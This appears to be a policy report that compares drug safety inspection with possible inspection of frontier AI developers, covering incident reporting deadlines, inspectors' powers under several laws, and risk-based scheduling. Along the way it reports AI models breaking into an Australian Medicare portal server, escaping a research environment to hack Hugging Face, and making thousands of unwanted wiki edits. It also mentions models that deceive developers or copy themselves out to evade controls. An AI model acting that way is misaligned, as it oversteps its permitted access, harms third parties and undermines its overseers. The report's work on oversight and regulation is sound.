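# Inspecting AI developers' safety processes: lessons from drug safety inspectorates

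## What drug safety inspectors do, and how inspection differs from approval

Pharmacovigilance is the collection, assessment and reporting of harms from medicines already in use. In Britain, the European Union and the United States, the law gives much of this work to the company responsible for the medicine (in Europe, the authorisation holder), and regulators send inspectors to check that the company does it. Inspectors read procedures, interview staff and search the company's database of side-effect reports, but they do not test the medicine itself. They check whether a complaint that reaches anyone in the company is passed to the regulator, and reflected in the leaflet inside the packet, when it should be.

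Companies that build advanced AI models have a comparable job. Their models sometimes cause harm that nobody foresaw, and the company often holds the best records of it. To judge whether a public authority could check how companies handle this harm, we first need to know what kind of check a drug safety inspection is. Medicines regulators use several kinds, and arguments about AI regulation often treat them as one.

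### Inspection, audit, evaluation and approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator gives permission based on experiments that show the product is safe. American drug law took that form in 1938, after a liquid version of a common strep medicine killed more than 100 people. The medicine contained a compound used as antifreeze, and the manufacturer had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. A generation later, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), famously used this power to reject the application for thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects.

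An evaluation tests the product itself, which for an AI model means finding out what it can do or tends to do. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a programme of this kind for drugs, sampling medicines already on the market and checking them against their authorised specifications (*Key figures in 2025*).

Audits and inspections look at how the company works. In an audit, the company itself or an outside party, usually under contract and without legal powers, checks that work against set criteria. Drug companies audit their own pharmacovigilance, and Module IV of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* is devoted to these audits. In an inspection, a public authority with legal powers over the company, or someone acting for that authority, examines the company's processes and records. Inspectors often check the audits. In the year to March 2022, inspectors from the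 UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) found failures to document any audit strategy, and strategies that left out critical parts of the safety work, according to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023).

### Three kinds of inspection, three regulators

Manufacturing inspectors check that a factory makes medicines of consistently high quality. Clinical-trial inspectors check that the trials behind an application protected their subjects and produced credible data. Pharmacovigilance inspectors check that the company has the people, systems and facilities to monitor safety once patients are taking the product. EMA's *Compliance* page also lists inspections of laboratory studies, which matter less here.

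The EMA coordinates inspections, develops standards and asks national authorities to make the visits, but it conducts no inspections itself. In 2025 its scientific committees requested ten pharmacovigilance inspections, while national programmes accounted for over 90% of the EU total. The national inspectorates share a common text, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014), which covers how to plan, conduct, report and follow up inspections.

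The MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)* explains that the agency has carried out statutory pharmacovigilance inspections since 2003 and, after Brexit, still draws largely on Module III, with British modifications, when it plans them. The operation is small, with 32 inspections of 30 companies in the year to March 2022. The FDA has its own inspectors and chooses which firms to inspect each year based on risk. It differs slightly in running clinical-trial inspections and side-effect-reporting inspections under one programme.

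Pharmacovigilance inspection is the closest match for AI. A factory-style check for consistency between batches would be of little use, because copies of a model are identical. The counterpart of clinical-trial inspection would be checking that a developer ran its evaluations the way it reported them, but this covers only the evidence for one product. Pharmacovigilance is needed because such evidence is limited. Tests before approval typically cover small groups, and some problems stay hidden until large numbers of people take the drug, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* page. The inspector therefore takes the product as given and examines the company's system for detecting problems, so a company can pass with a risky drug or fail with a nearly harmless one.

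### One side effect, from phone call to leaflet

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist phones a drug company's information line because a patient taking the company's new blood-pressure tablet has collapsed and gone to hospital.

A pharmacist's call to a drug company becomes a valid report once the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. Under US rules, the reporting period starts on the day the company, or a contractor working for it, receives this information. An inspector following the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Drug Experience (PADE) Inspections Compliance Program* (2022) checks whether the company monitors places where such reports could appear, including lawsuits, complaint files and its own social media pages, and whether the recorded date of receipt is correct.

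Staff then decide whether the event is serious and whether it is expected, meaning that the current US label already lists it. The inspector asks how staff make both judgements, because an event wrongly judged non-serious or expected does not get expedited reporting. For serious and unexpected events, the inspector also checks whether staff investigated promptly and recorded each attempt to get missing details.

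One patient's collapse proves little, so the company should also look for patterns across its reports, its studies and the scientific literature, a process called signal detection. Inspectors following Module III check whether staff used all the relevant sources, applied a suitable method of analysis and acted on what they found.

A company must report each serious, unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it, without waiting for a pattern to emerge. Other unprompted domestic reports can go in the periodic report, which is due quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. Inspectors ask the company to justify each late report, compare a sample of reports with the original documents, and look for anything the company knew but didn't report. MHRA inspectors found that one company had failed to submit periodic safety reports for four active substances.

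If the pattern holds up, the warning changes, and inspectors check whether the new leaflet is in the box. In the same year, the MHRA found that a company had released a large number of packs of two products with out-of-date leaflets, well past the six-month limit for switching to the new ones. The missing safety information was serious enough to affect patients, and testing the pills would not have revealed that it was missing.

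### One AI incident, from server log to government inbox

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. An inspector would first want the developer's safety framework and risk reports. A safety framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. For example, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI judged in the summer of 2026 that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own framework. A risk report is the developer's periodic written case about the risks its models pose and the safeguards in place. The closest equivalent for medicines is the periodic safety report.

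On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting interface, without a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog timeline based on OpenAI's account and press reports. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

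This was a research model that was not on sale. An AI inspectorate that copied pharmacovigilance literally and looked only at what a developer had released would have missed it. A less prominent item in Module III is the better precedent, because it has inspectors also check how companies report unexpected serious reactions from clinical trials.

Receiving a report takes a drug company one phone call, but OpenAI took about two months to discover the access. It found the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An inspector would ask what monitoring was running in June and who was responsible for reading the results. Receipt is also harder to define for an AI developer. A drug company usually learns of a harm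 because somebody reports it, whereas a developer's own systems may hold a record from the start. A rule could start the reporting clock when the system writes the log or when a person reads it, but the second option would give companies a reason not to read their logs.

When reviewing the assessment, the inspector would want to know who judged how serious the access was, and from what records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers should keep and give to investigators on request. Makers of approved drugs in the US already have to keep side-effect records for ten years.

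The search for a pattern partly worked, since one incident led OpenAI to another. Outsiders also search for patterns. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had reached 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. However, it can include only incidents that people outside the developers learn about.

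OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, 84 days after the access and nearly four weeks after finding it. Under the drug timetable, the report would have been due around the end of August, even if the clock had started only in the middle of that month. OpenAI said it had meant to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under the FDA's rule, a company can't wait for its investigation to finish, because four facts are enough to start the clock and the detail can follow. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

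The recipient was hardly better prepared. The notice was an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security and intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. By contrast, drug companies file with the FDA through an electronic gateway that returns a delivery notice, and inspectors check that the companies keep these notices.

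For an AI developer, the equivalent of a changed leaflet is a changed safeguard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and announced tighter test environments and closer monitoring of the reasoning its models write out. As with the leaflet, an inspector would check whether the announced controls are actually in place on every training run.

Another OpenAI incident shows why somebody needs to define "expected" for AI. OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, dating back to mid-May, to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. The incident became public when outside researchers published their documentation. OpenAI called it "similar to the ones we'd shared" and said that no clear standard for such reports yet exists, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A drug company can argue similarly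 about a side effect already on the label. It then doesn't have to meet the 15-day deadline, but it must still report the case to the regulator by the time of the next periodic report.

### The queue objection

The 2024 proposals for "an FDA for AI" mostly concerned the FDA's power to approve products, and much less the work of its inspectors. *Certified Safe* sets out one example in detail, although it borrows chiefly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than some large amount of computation, and would then have to pass an agreed set of experiments before releasing it. The scheme also requires safety and security measures after release, but it is mainly a system of permissions.

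David Sacks, a podcast host who had been President Trump's AI czar, attacked the idea of an AI agency in August 2026. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and vehicles. Sacks wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replied that regulated trades stay competitive, and gave San Francisco's roughly 3,000 restaurants as an example. That is a fair answer to the charge that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't address the queues, because a model that needs approval has to wait for it.

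A medicine's launch does not need to wait for a pharmacovigilance inspection, and the product normally stays on sale while one to four inspectors spend two to five days on site or working remotely. The MHRA does most of these inspections after authorisation. Only three of the 32 in the year to March 2022 took place before a product's launch. Under Module III, inspections before authorisation are optional, and regulators should develop principles for requesting them so that unnecessary ones do not delay a medicine. Inspections still take up companies' staff time, and in AI this burden would fall on American developers and not on Chinese ones, but it is a much smaller handicap than the one Sacks described.

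Some medicines can't be sold until an inspection has taken place. The FDA conducts inspections for about 20% of the applications it reviews, to confirm among other things that the factory can make the product consistently and that the data are accurate. If lawmakers required a similar inspection before each AI model could be released, Sacks's queue would form. Under Module III, a regulator may also withhold new approvals from a company until the company corrects its failures, but this delays only the company at fault.

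Allowing release without a prior inspection also has a drawback. Inspectors could have gone to OpenAI in May and asked how anyone there would notice a model that had got into a government server. They would have recorded a bad answer in their report, but the model would have kept running unless the law also gave them power to stop the work.

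## What an AI inspector could check, and under what powers

Medicines law requires drug companies to monitor side effects and to open their files to safety inspectors. AI laws have begun to give developers written duties, but so far they give public officials very little power to go and check whether developers meet them.

### What medicines law gives an inspector

The EU's main medicines law, Directive 2001/83/EC, requires each company that holds a marketing authorisation to keep a pharmacovigilance system master file describing how it monitors safety. A national authority can ask for a copy at any time, and the company has seven days to send it. Under a 2012 implementing regulation, the file covers where the company does its safety work, which databases it uses, how staff process reports, which tasks contractors perform and which audits the company has planned or completed. The company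 must also note the main findings of its own audits in the file, and can remove a note only after it has finished the corrective work. An inspector can therefore learn before a visit which main problems the company has found but not finished fixing.

The directive also requires a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the system. This gives inspectors someone to question and makes it harder for a company to blame a failure on another department.

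Britain kept the requirements for a master file and a responsible person in its Human Medicines Regulations 2012. They also let inspectors enter business premises and demand and copy documents, and they make it an offence to obstruct an inspector.

American law does not require a master file or a responsible person, as European law does. But FDA rules require written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA staff enter premises at reasonable times and copy the required records, and it makes refusal a crime. Since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated if the company that makes or stores it delays, denies or limits an inspection of the site. Selling the drug is then illegal, which is a much bigger threat to most companies than a fine.

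### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework on ten topics, follow it and review it at least once a year. The topics include risk thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the company's own use of its models.

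Several of the duties have deadlines, which makes them easy to check. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter.

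Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is less precise than the deadline. An incident counts if loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights causes death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

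Based on the public account, the OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal probably did none of this. If so, OpenAI's 84-day delay in reporting would not have broken any deadline in SB 53, even if the server had been in California, and an inspector would have had no late report to record.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the records behind them or to enter a developer's premises. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. State attorneys general can usually issue subpoenas when they investigate a possible violation, but they need some reason to start looking. Routine inspections are useful largely because inspectors can do them without first suspecting a violation.

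New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It defines a critical safety incident as California does, but gives developers 72 hours to report one. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the clock can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The FDA's four facts start a reporting clock in the same way.

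Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York, renew it every two years and name three contacts. The main contact is the closest equivalent in any of the state laws to Europe's responsible person, but handles official inquiries rather than running the safety system. The new office may adopt further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could perhaps use its rules to require something like a master file. The Act does not give it a power of entry. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

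Lawmakers in both states considered stronger outside checks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, reports that early versions of RAISE required developers to use third-party evaluators, but that lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California lawmakers added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but left it out of the final text.

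Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

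According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls and identifies material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and provide the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to that copy.

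This is an audit, not an inspection, because the developer hires the auditor. (The section on staffing discusses who should choose and pay the auditor.) The state sees only the parts of the auditor's report that the developer did not redact. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. This matters for drafting inspection powers, because if a company routes its safety reviews through its lawyers, a power to copy records may not cover the most important ones.

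### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for developers of the most capable ones. Those duties are broad, so a code of practice fills in the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information and model access.

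The code is currently the most detailed text an AI inspector could work from. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include a root cause analysis. A model's entry into a government server looks a lot like a cybersecurity breach, but it's less clear how the code applies to a research model that the company never released and that did its damage in Australia.

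The European Commission also has legal powers that the American state laws lack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to assess whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access for the evaluation through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses information or access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

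None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. EU product safety law does let officials enter business premises, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 extends such powers to the Commission's AI Office when a company builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, on its own model. But those powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, and most of the duties an inspector would want to check here apply to the model. The Commission could not begin enforcing the model rules until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use its powers.

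| Law | Status | A duty specific enough to check | Who may demand records | Entry to premises | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines law (EU, UK, US) | In force | Report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | Inspectors | Yes | Prosecution in the UK and US; varies within the EU |
| California SB 53 | In force | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nobody under the Act itself | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
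| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under the Act itself, but the new office can require more reports | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Have an independent audit every year | The hired auditor; the state receives the audit report | No known state power | Civil penalties |
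| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission | Not for the duties on models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Registered auditors and embedded evaluators

California returned to outside checks in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the same day. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

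The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors listed in it may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition covers audits of the company but not evaluations of its models.

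The two laws regulate the auditors and will give California a list of qualified ones, but SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic to hire one.

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would change this by having the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Some developers have let outsiders in voluntarily, which a later section covers, but an evaluator assigned by the state would be much closer to an inspector than the Illinois auditor is.

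The sponsor of AB 1 argues that SB 53 left too much to the companies' goodwill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

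The bill would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. It would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. Such an order would have allowed a response beyond a written report if someone had found a dangerous model running in May.

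The bill would also cover more companies than SB 53. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, rather than by revenue, and lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog commentary, describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The California Department of Justice co-sponsors the bill, which improves its chances, but it is new and legislators may well rewrite it. A companion bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and development.

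As of June 2026, when CSIS's account ends, there was no equivalent federal law. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal framework that would override state laws. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had evaluation agreements with five developers. These arrangements concern tests of models, and a company that hasn't agreed to take part has no obligation to the testers.

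In September, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, and Newsom also called for federal rules. A federal law could override much of the state legislation, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Ten duties an inspector could test

An inspector with the power to demand records would already have plenty to examine. The table lists duties from the state laws and the EU code, and its last column lists the records that would show whether the company had complied.

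| Duty | Where it comes from | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents on time | All three state laws, EU code | The first system alert, the time somebody read it and the receipt from the authority |
| Find the root cause of serious incidents | EU code | The investigation file, the four-weekly reports and the final report |
| Review risks before release or extensive internal use | State laws, through the framework | The dated assessment, the minutes of the decision and the date staff first got access |
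| Tell the state about risks from internal use | All three state laws | The full assessments behind each quarterly summary |
| Apply the safeguards promised for each risk threshold | State laws, through the framework | Test results, and the settings on the model as it runs |
| Publish and justify framework changes within 30 days | SB 53, RAISE | Version history and the approval of each change |
| Protect unreleased weights | State laws, through the framework; EU code | The list of people and programs with access, and the access logs |
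| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE | The internal evidence for each published claim |
| Let safety staff raise concerns anonymously | SB 53 | The case log without names, the monthly updates and the quarterly papers for directors |
| Keep the unredacted originals of published documents | SB 53, RAISE | The originals, for five years |

Much of this means comparing dates. An inspector might pick one model and ask when employees could first use it for their ordinary work. If the access log shows 3 March, but the risk assessment that the framework required beforehand is dated 20 March, the inspector has found a failure without having to know how dangerous the model is. British inspectors caught the out-of-date medicine leaflets in much the same way.

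Checking the safeguards is harder and probably matters more. Once OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity risks "critical", its framework should have determined what happened next. An inspector would list the safeguards the framework requires at that level, then look for each one on the systems running the model.

The state laws don't require a file that brings these records together. The EU comes closer by requiring developers to keep technical documentation about each model and give it to the AI Office on request, but that documentation mainly describes the model and its testing. A proper AI master file would list every model in use, including research models, along with the monitoring on each one, the people who read the alerts, the contractors involved and any open audit findings. It would also name one person responsible for the whole system.

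### Can inspectors work with immature standards?

The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 partly because national and international AI standards are still developing. It argued that by creating its own auditing regime in the meantime, California would add to a patchwork of rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

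The objection is a good one when an inspector has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. Illinois tells its auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Auditors can borrow rules on independence and sampling from financial auditing, but those rules don't specify how often a filter may fail to stop dangerous requests before it counts as inadequate. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have reason to complain if a fine depended on which of them did the audit.

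The lack of an international standard is a much weaker objection to inspecting the other duties on the list. Inspectors don't need one to establish that a report arrived four weeks late or that a promised assessment doesn't exist. They could start with those duties and leave the contested judgements for later. The danger is that they would then spend their time on paperwork, because they can grade it, and leave the quality of the safeguards unexamined.

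In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes supervision, which combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. The model is banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before launch and require changes, without needing a complete rulebook first. Wills argues that immature standards are a reason to get officials inside developers early, because the government builds the expertise to write better standards that way. Supervisors could begin by spreading good practices from one developer to another, and delay a deployment or revoke a licence only if they found serious risks.

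Wills acknowledges several drawbacks of supervision. Supervisors may act arbitrarily, or become too deferential to companies that could hire them at much higher salaries. Developers may not know what compliance requires. The supervisors' files would also become a target for hackers, a serious problem when those files describe the weaknesses of the most capable models.

The argument for early access is convincing, but the full proposal depends on a law that forbids certain activities, such as training above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. None of the state laws comes close to that. Discretion also fits awkwardly with inspection, where a finding means that a company failed to meet a requirement. A workable compromise would be for inspectors to record findings only against written duties and raise other concerns as questions that the company must answer in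 writing. The company would then face no penalty under an unpublished standard, and the regulator would still get answers about its other concerns.

### Does holding firms to their own frameworks reward weak ones?

SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it sets few minimum standards for what the developer must commit to. Suppose one company promises to test its models every month but tests them only every quarter, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and never does. The first can be fined for breaking its promise. The second is in a safer legal position despite having a worse safety programme, so developers have a reason to keep their commitments vague.

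Medicines law mostly avoids this problem. A drug company writes its own procedures and describes them in its master file, but it doesn't choose the deadline for reporting a serious side effect. Some AI rules are moving in the same direction. RAISE requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which at least makes "as appropriate" harder to defend. The EU code sets a minimum for security by requiring signatories to protect their models against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. AB 1 would also require companies to assess catastrophic risk before internal use, whatever they had promised in their frameworks.

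Even without a legal minimum standard, inspection would discourage vagueness. An inspector who visits several developers can see when one has left out a safeguard the others treat as basic, and under Wills's model could press for a change. The inspector could also examine the records behind changes to a framework. A developer may lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if it dropped a promise the week after its own tests showed that a model would break it, the inspector would want to see the minutes of the meeting where that was decided.

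## Choosing which developers and processes to inspect, and when

No inspectorate can check every duty at every company, even with full legal powers. The MHRA made 69 pharmacovigilance inspections in the two years to March 2022, in a market with hundreds of authorisation holders, so most were not inspected. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer companies to cover, but it would still have to decide what to inspect and when.

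### How the MHRA chooses

EMA's Module III lists 17 factors that a regulator may consider when planning inspections. The MHRA groups them more simply. It looks at the product's risks, particularly if the active substance or biological medicine is new, and at how complicated the company's safety system is. It also considers the size and complexity of the organisations involved, including contractors, and their record at earlier inspections.

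A new product is a reason to inspect because few people have taken it yet, and so is outsourcing, because a report can get lost each time one firm passes it to another. Several other factors in Module III are changes, such as a merger, a new safety database or a new responsible person. A system that worked well last year may not work as well after any of these.

A little evidence suggests that this approach sends inspectors to the right places. In the year to March 2019, the MHRA chose companies with biological medicines, whose safety can vary between batches, for half of its 18 inspections. Five of those nine inspections examined how the company looked for new side effects, and all five produced a major finding on that subject.

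The MHRA usually schedules a visit to inspect a safety system, product or study rather than a company as such. From 2019 it went further and divided its programme into four parts, described in its 2020–21 report. Each part has its own objective, and the MHRA planned to give each its own risk assessment. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent question for an AI developer.

| Part of the programme | What MHRA inspectors check | Nearest question for an AI developer |
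|---|---|---|
| Routine pharmacovigilance | Whether the company can find, describe and report new risks | Do staff notice incidents and report them on time? |
| Routine risk management and communication | Whether safety updates reach patients and doctors | Do users learn about newly discovered risks? |
| Additional risk minimisation | Whether the company carries out special measures for a risky product, such as a pregnancy prevention programme | Are the extra safeguards for the most capable models switched on? |
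| Safety studies after authorisation | Whether the study follows its approved plan | Did staff run the evaluations the way the developer reported them? |

Narrower inspections produce fewer findings. The average fell from just under six per inspection to about four in 2020–21. The MHRA attributed this partly to the smaller scope and partly to the pandemic, which changed its priorities, so the fall is not proof that companies had improved.

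Dividing the programme also makes its gaps visible. In those two years, the MHRA made 12 inspections focused on routine risk management, the part that catches out-of-date leaflets. All 12 followed a tip or an earlier critical finding, and none came from the routine schedule.

### From a risk score to a date

Inspectorates can turn these factors into a timetable in two main ways. They can rank all the sites and visit as many as they have staff for, or they can give each site a rating that sets the time until its next visit. The clearest examples of both come from factory inspections, but the methods would work equally well for safety systems.

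The FDA ranks drug factories for inspection by risk. Until 2005 it mostly aimed to inspect each American drug factory every two years, and in 2012 Congress removed that fixed interval from the law. Staff now calculate a risk score for each factory under *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), an internal manual of the FDA's drug centre. The score is based on the type of site, the time since the last inspection, the record of the factory and of its country or region, the number of patients exposed, warning signs such as recalls, and the dangers of the product. A sterile injection, for example, carries more inherent risk than most tablets.

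The FDA puts the highest-scoring factories on its inspection list, whose length depends on how many inspections the agency can carry out. Staff also add any factory that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score. They review the factors and their weights every year, using statistics to check whether the factors are associated with actual problems.

*A Recommended Model for Risk-Based Inspection Planning in the GMP Environment* (2012), from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, sets intervals between inspections using a two-page worksheet that an inspector can complete in a few minutes after a visit. The inspector scores the site from 1 to 3 for both complexity and criticality (how hard it would be to replace what the site supplies). Multiplying the two scores gives the intrinsic risk, which is low at 1 or 2, medium at 3 or 4, and high at 6 or 9.

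The inspector then rates compliance risk from the latest inspection. One critical finding, or more than five major ones, makes the risk high. One to five major findings make it medium, and it is low if there are no critical or major findings. A second grid combines the two risks.

| | Low intrinsic risk | Medium intrinsic risk | High intrinsic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low compliance risk** | A: 2 to 3 years | A: 2 to 3 years | B: 1 to 2 years |
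| **Medium compliance risk** | A: 2 to 3 years | B: 1 to 2 years | C: under 1 year |
| **High compliance risk** | B: 1 to 2 years | C: under 1 year | C: under 1 year |

Suppose inspectors record two major findings at a plant that is the only supplier of a sterile vaccine, and two more at a plant that makes an ordinary tablet with many substitutes. The vaccine plant scores 9 for intrinsic risk, is rated C and should expect inspectors back within a year. The tablet plant scores perhaps 1, is rated A and may not see them for two or three years. An inspector who thinks the grid's interval is wrong can change it, but should write down why.

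The FDA's method always fits the budget because the agency inspects only as many factories on its list as it has staff for. But a factory with a middling score could wait a very long time, although its score gradually rises as time passes since its last inspection. The PIC/S method gives every site an inspection date, but there may not be enough inspectors to keep all the dates.

Neither method would distinguish much between frontier developers. They would all score 3 for complexity. They would probably all score 3 for criticality too, if we read it as the harm a failure could do, which makes more sense for AI than difficulty of replacement. Every developer would then fall in the right-hand column of the grid and be visited every one to two years if its record was clean, or every year if it wasn't.

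### Inspections for cause

A specific concern can prompt a for-cause inspection outside the regular schedule. EMA's Module III gives a long list of possible triggers, including late or missing reports, a mismatch between a company's reports and other sources, a missed deadline for answering the regulator, and slow progress in fixing earlier findings. A company can also trigger a visit by telling the public about a safety concern before it tells the authorities. The MHRA also counts tips from whistleblowers as a trigger, and may arrive with little or no notice.

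Inspectors don't normally use the scoring system for a concern of this kind. PIC/S advises that a formal risk tool is usually neither necessary nor helpful for deciding whether to make an emergency visit. The FDA removes factories already facing enforcement from its routine list and decides separately when to go back. The MHRA will probably re-inspect within 12 to 18 months after a critical finding, but otherwise sets no date.

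For-cause visits take up a large and unpredictable share of the work. The MHRA reports that they made up two of its 18 inspections in 2018–19, 21 of 37 in 2020–21, when it gave them priority during the pandemic, and 14 of 32 the year after. An AI inspectorate that filled its calendar with routine visits would therefore have to cancel many of them, and would do better to keep perhaps half of its time free.

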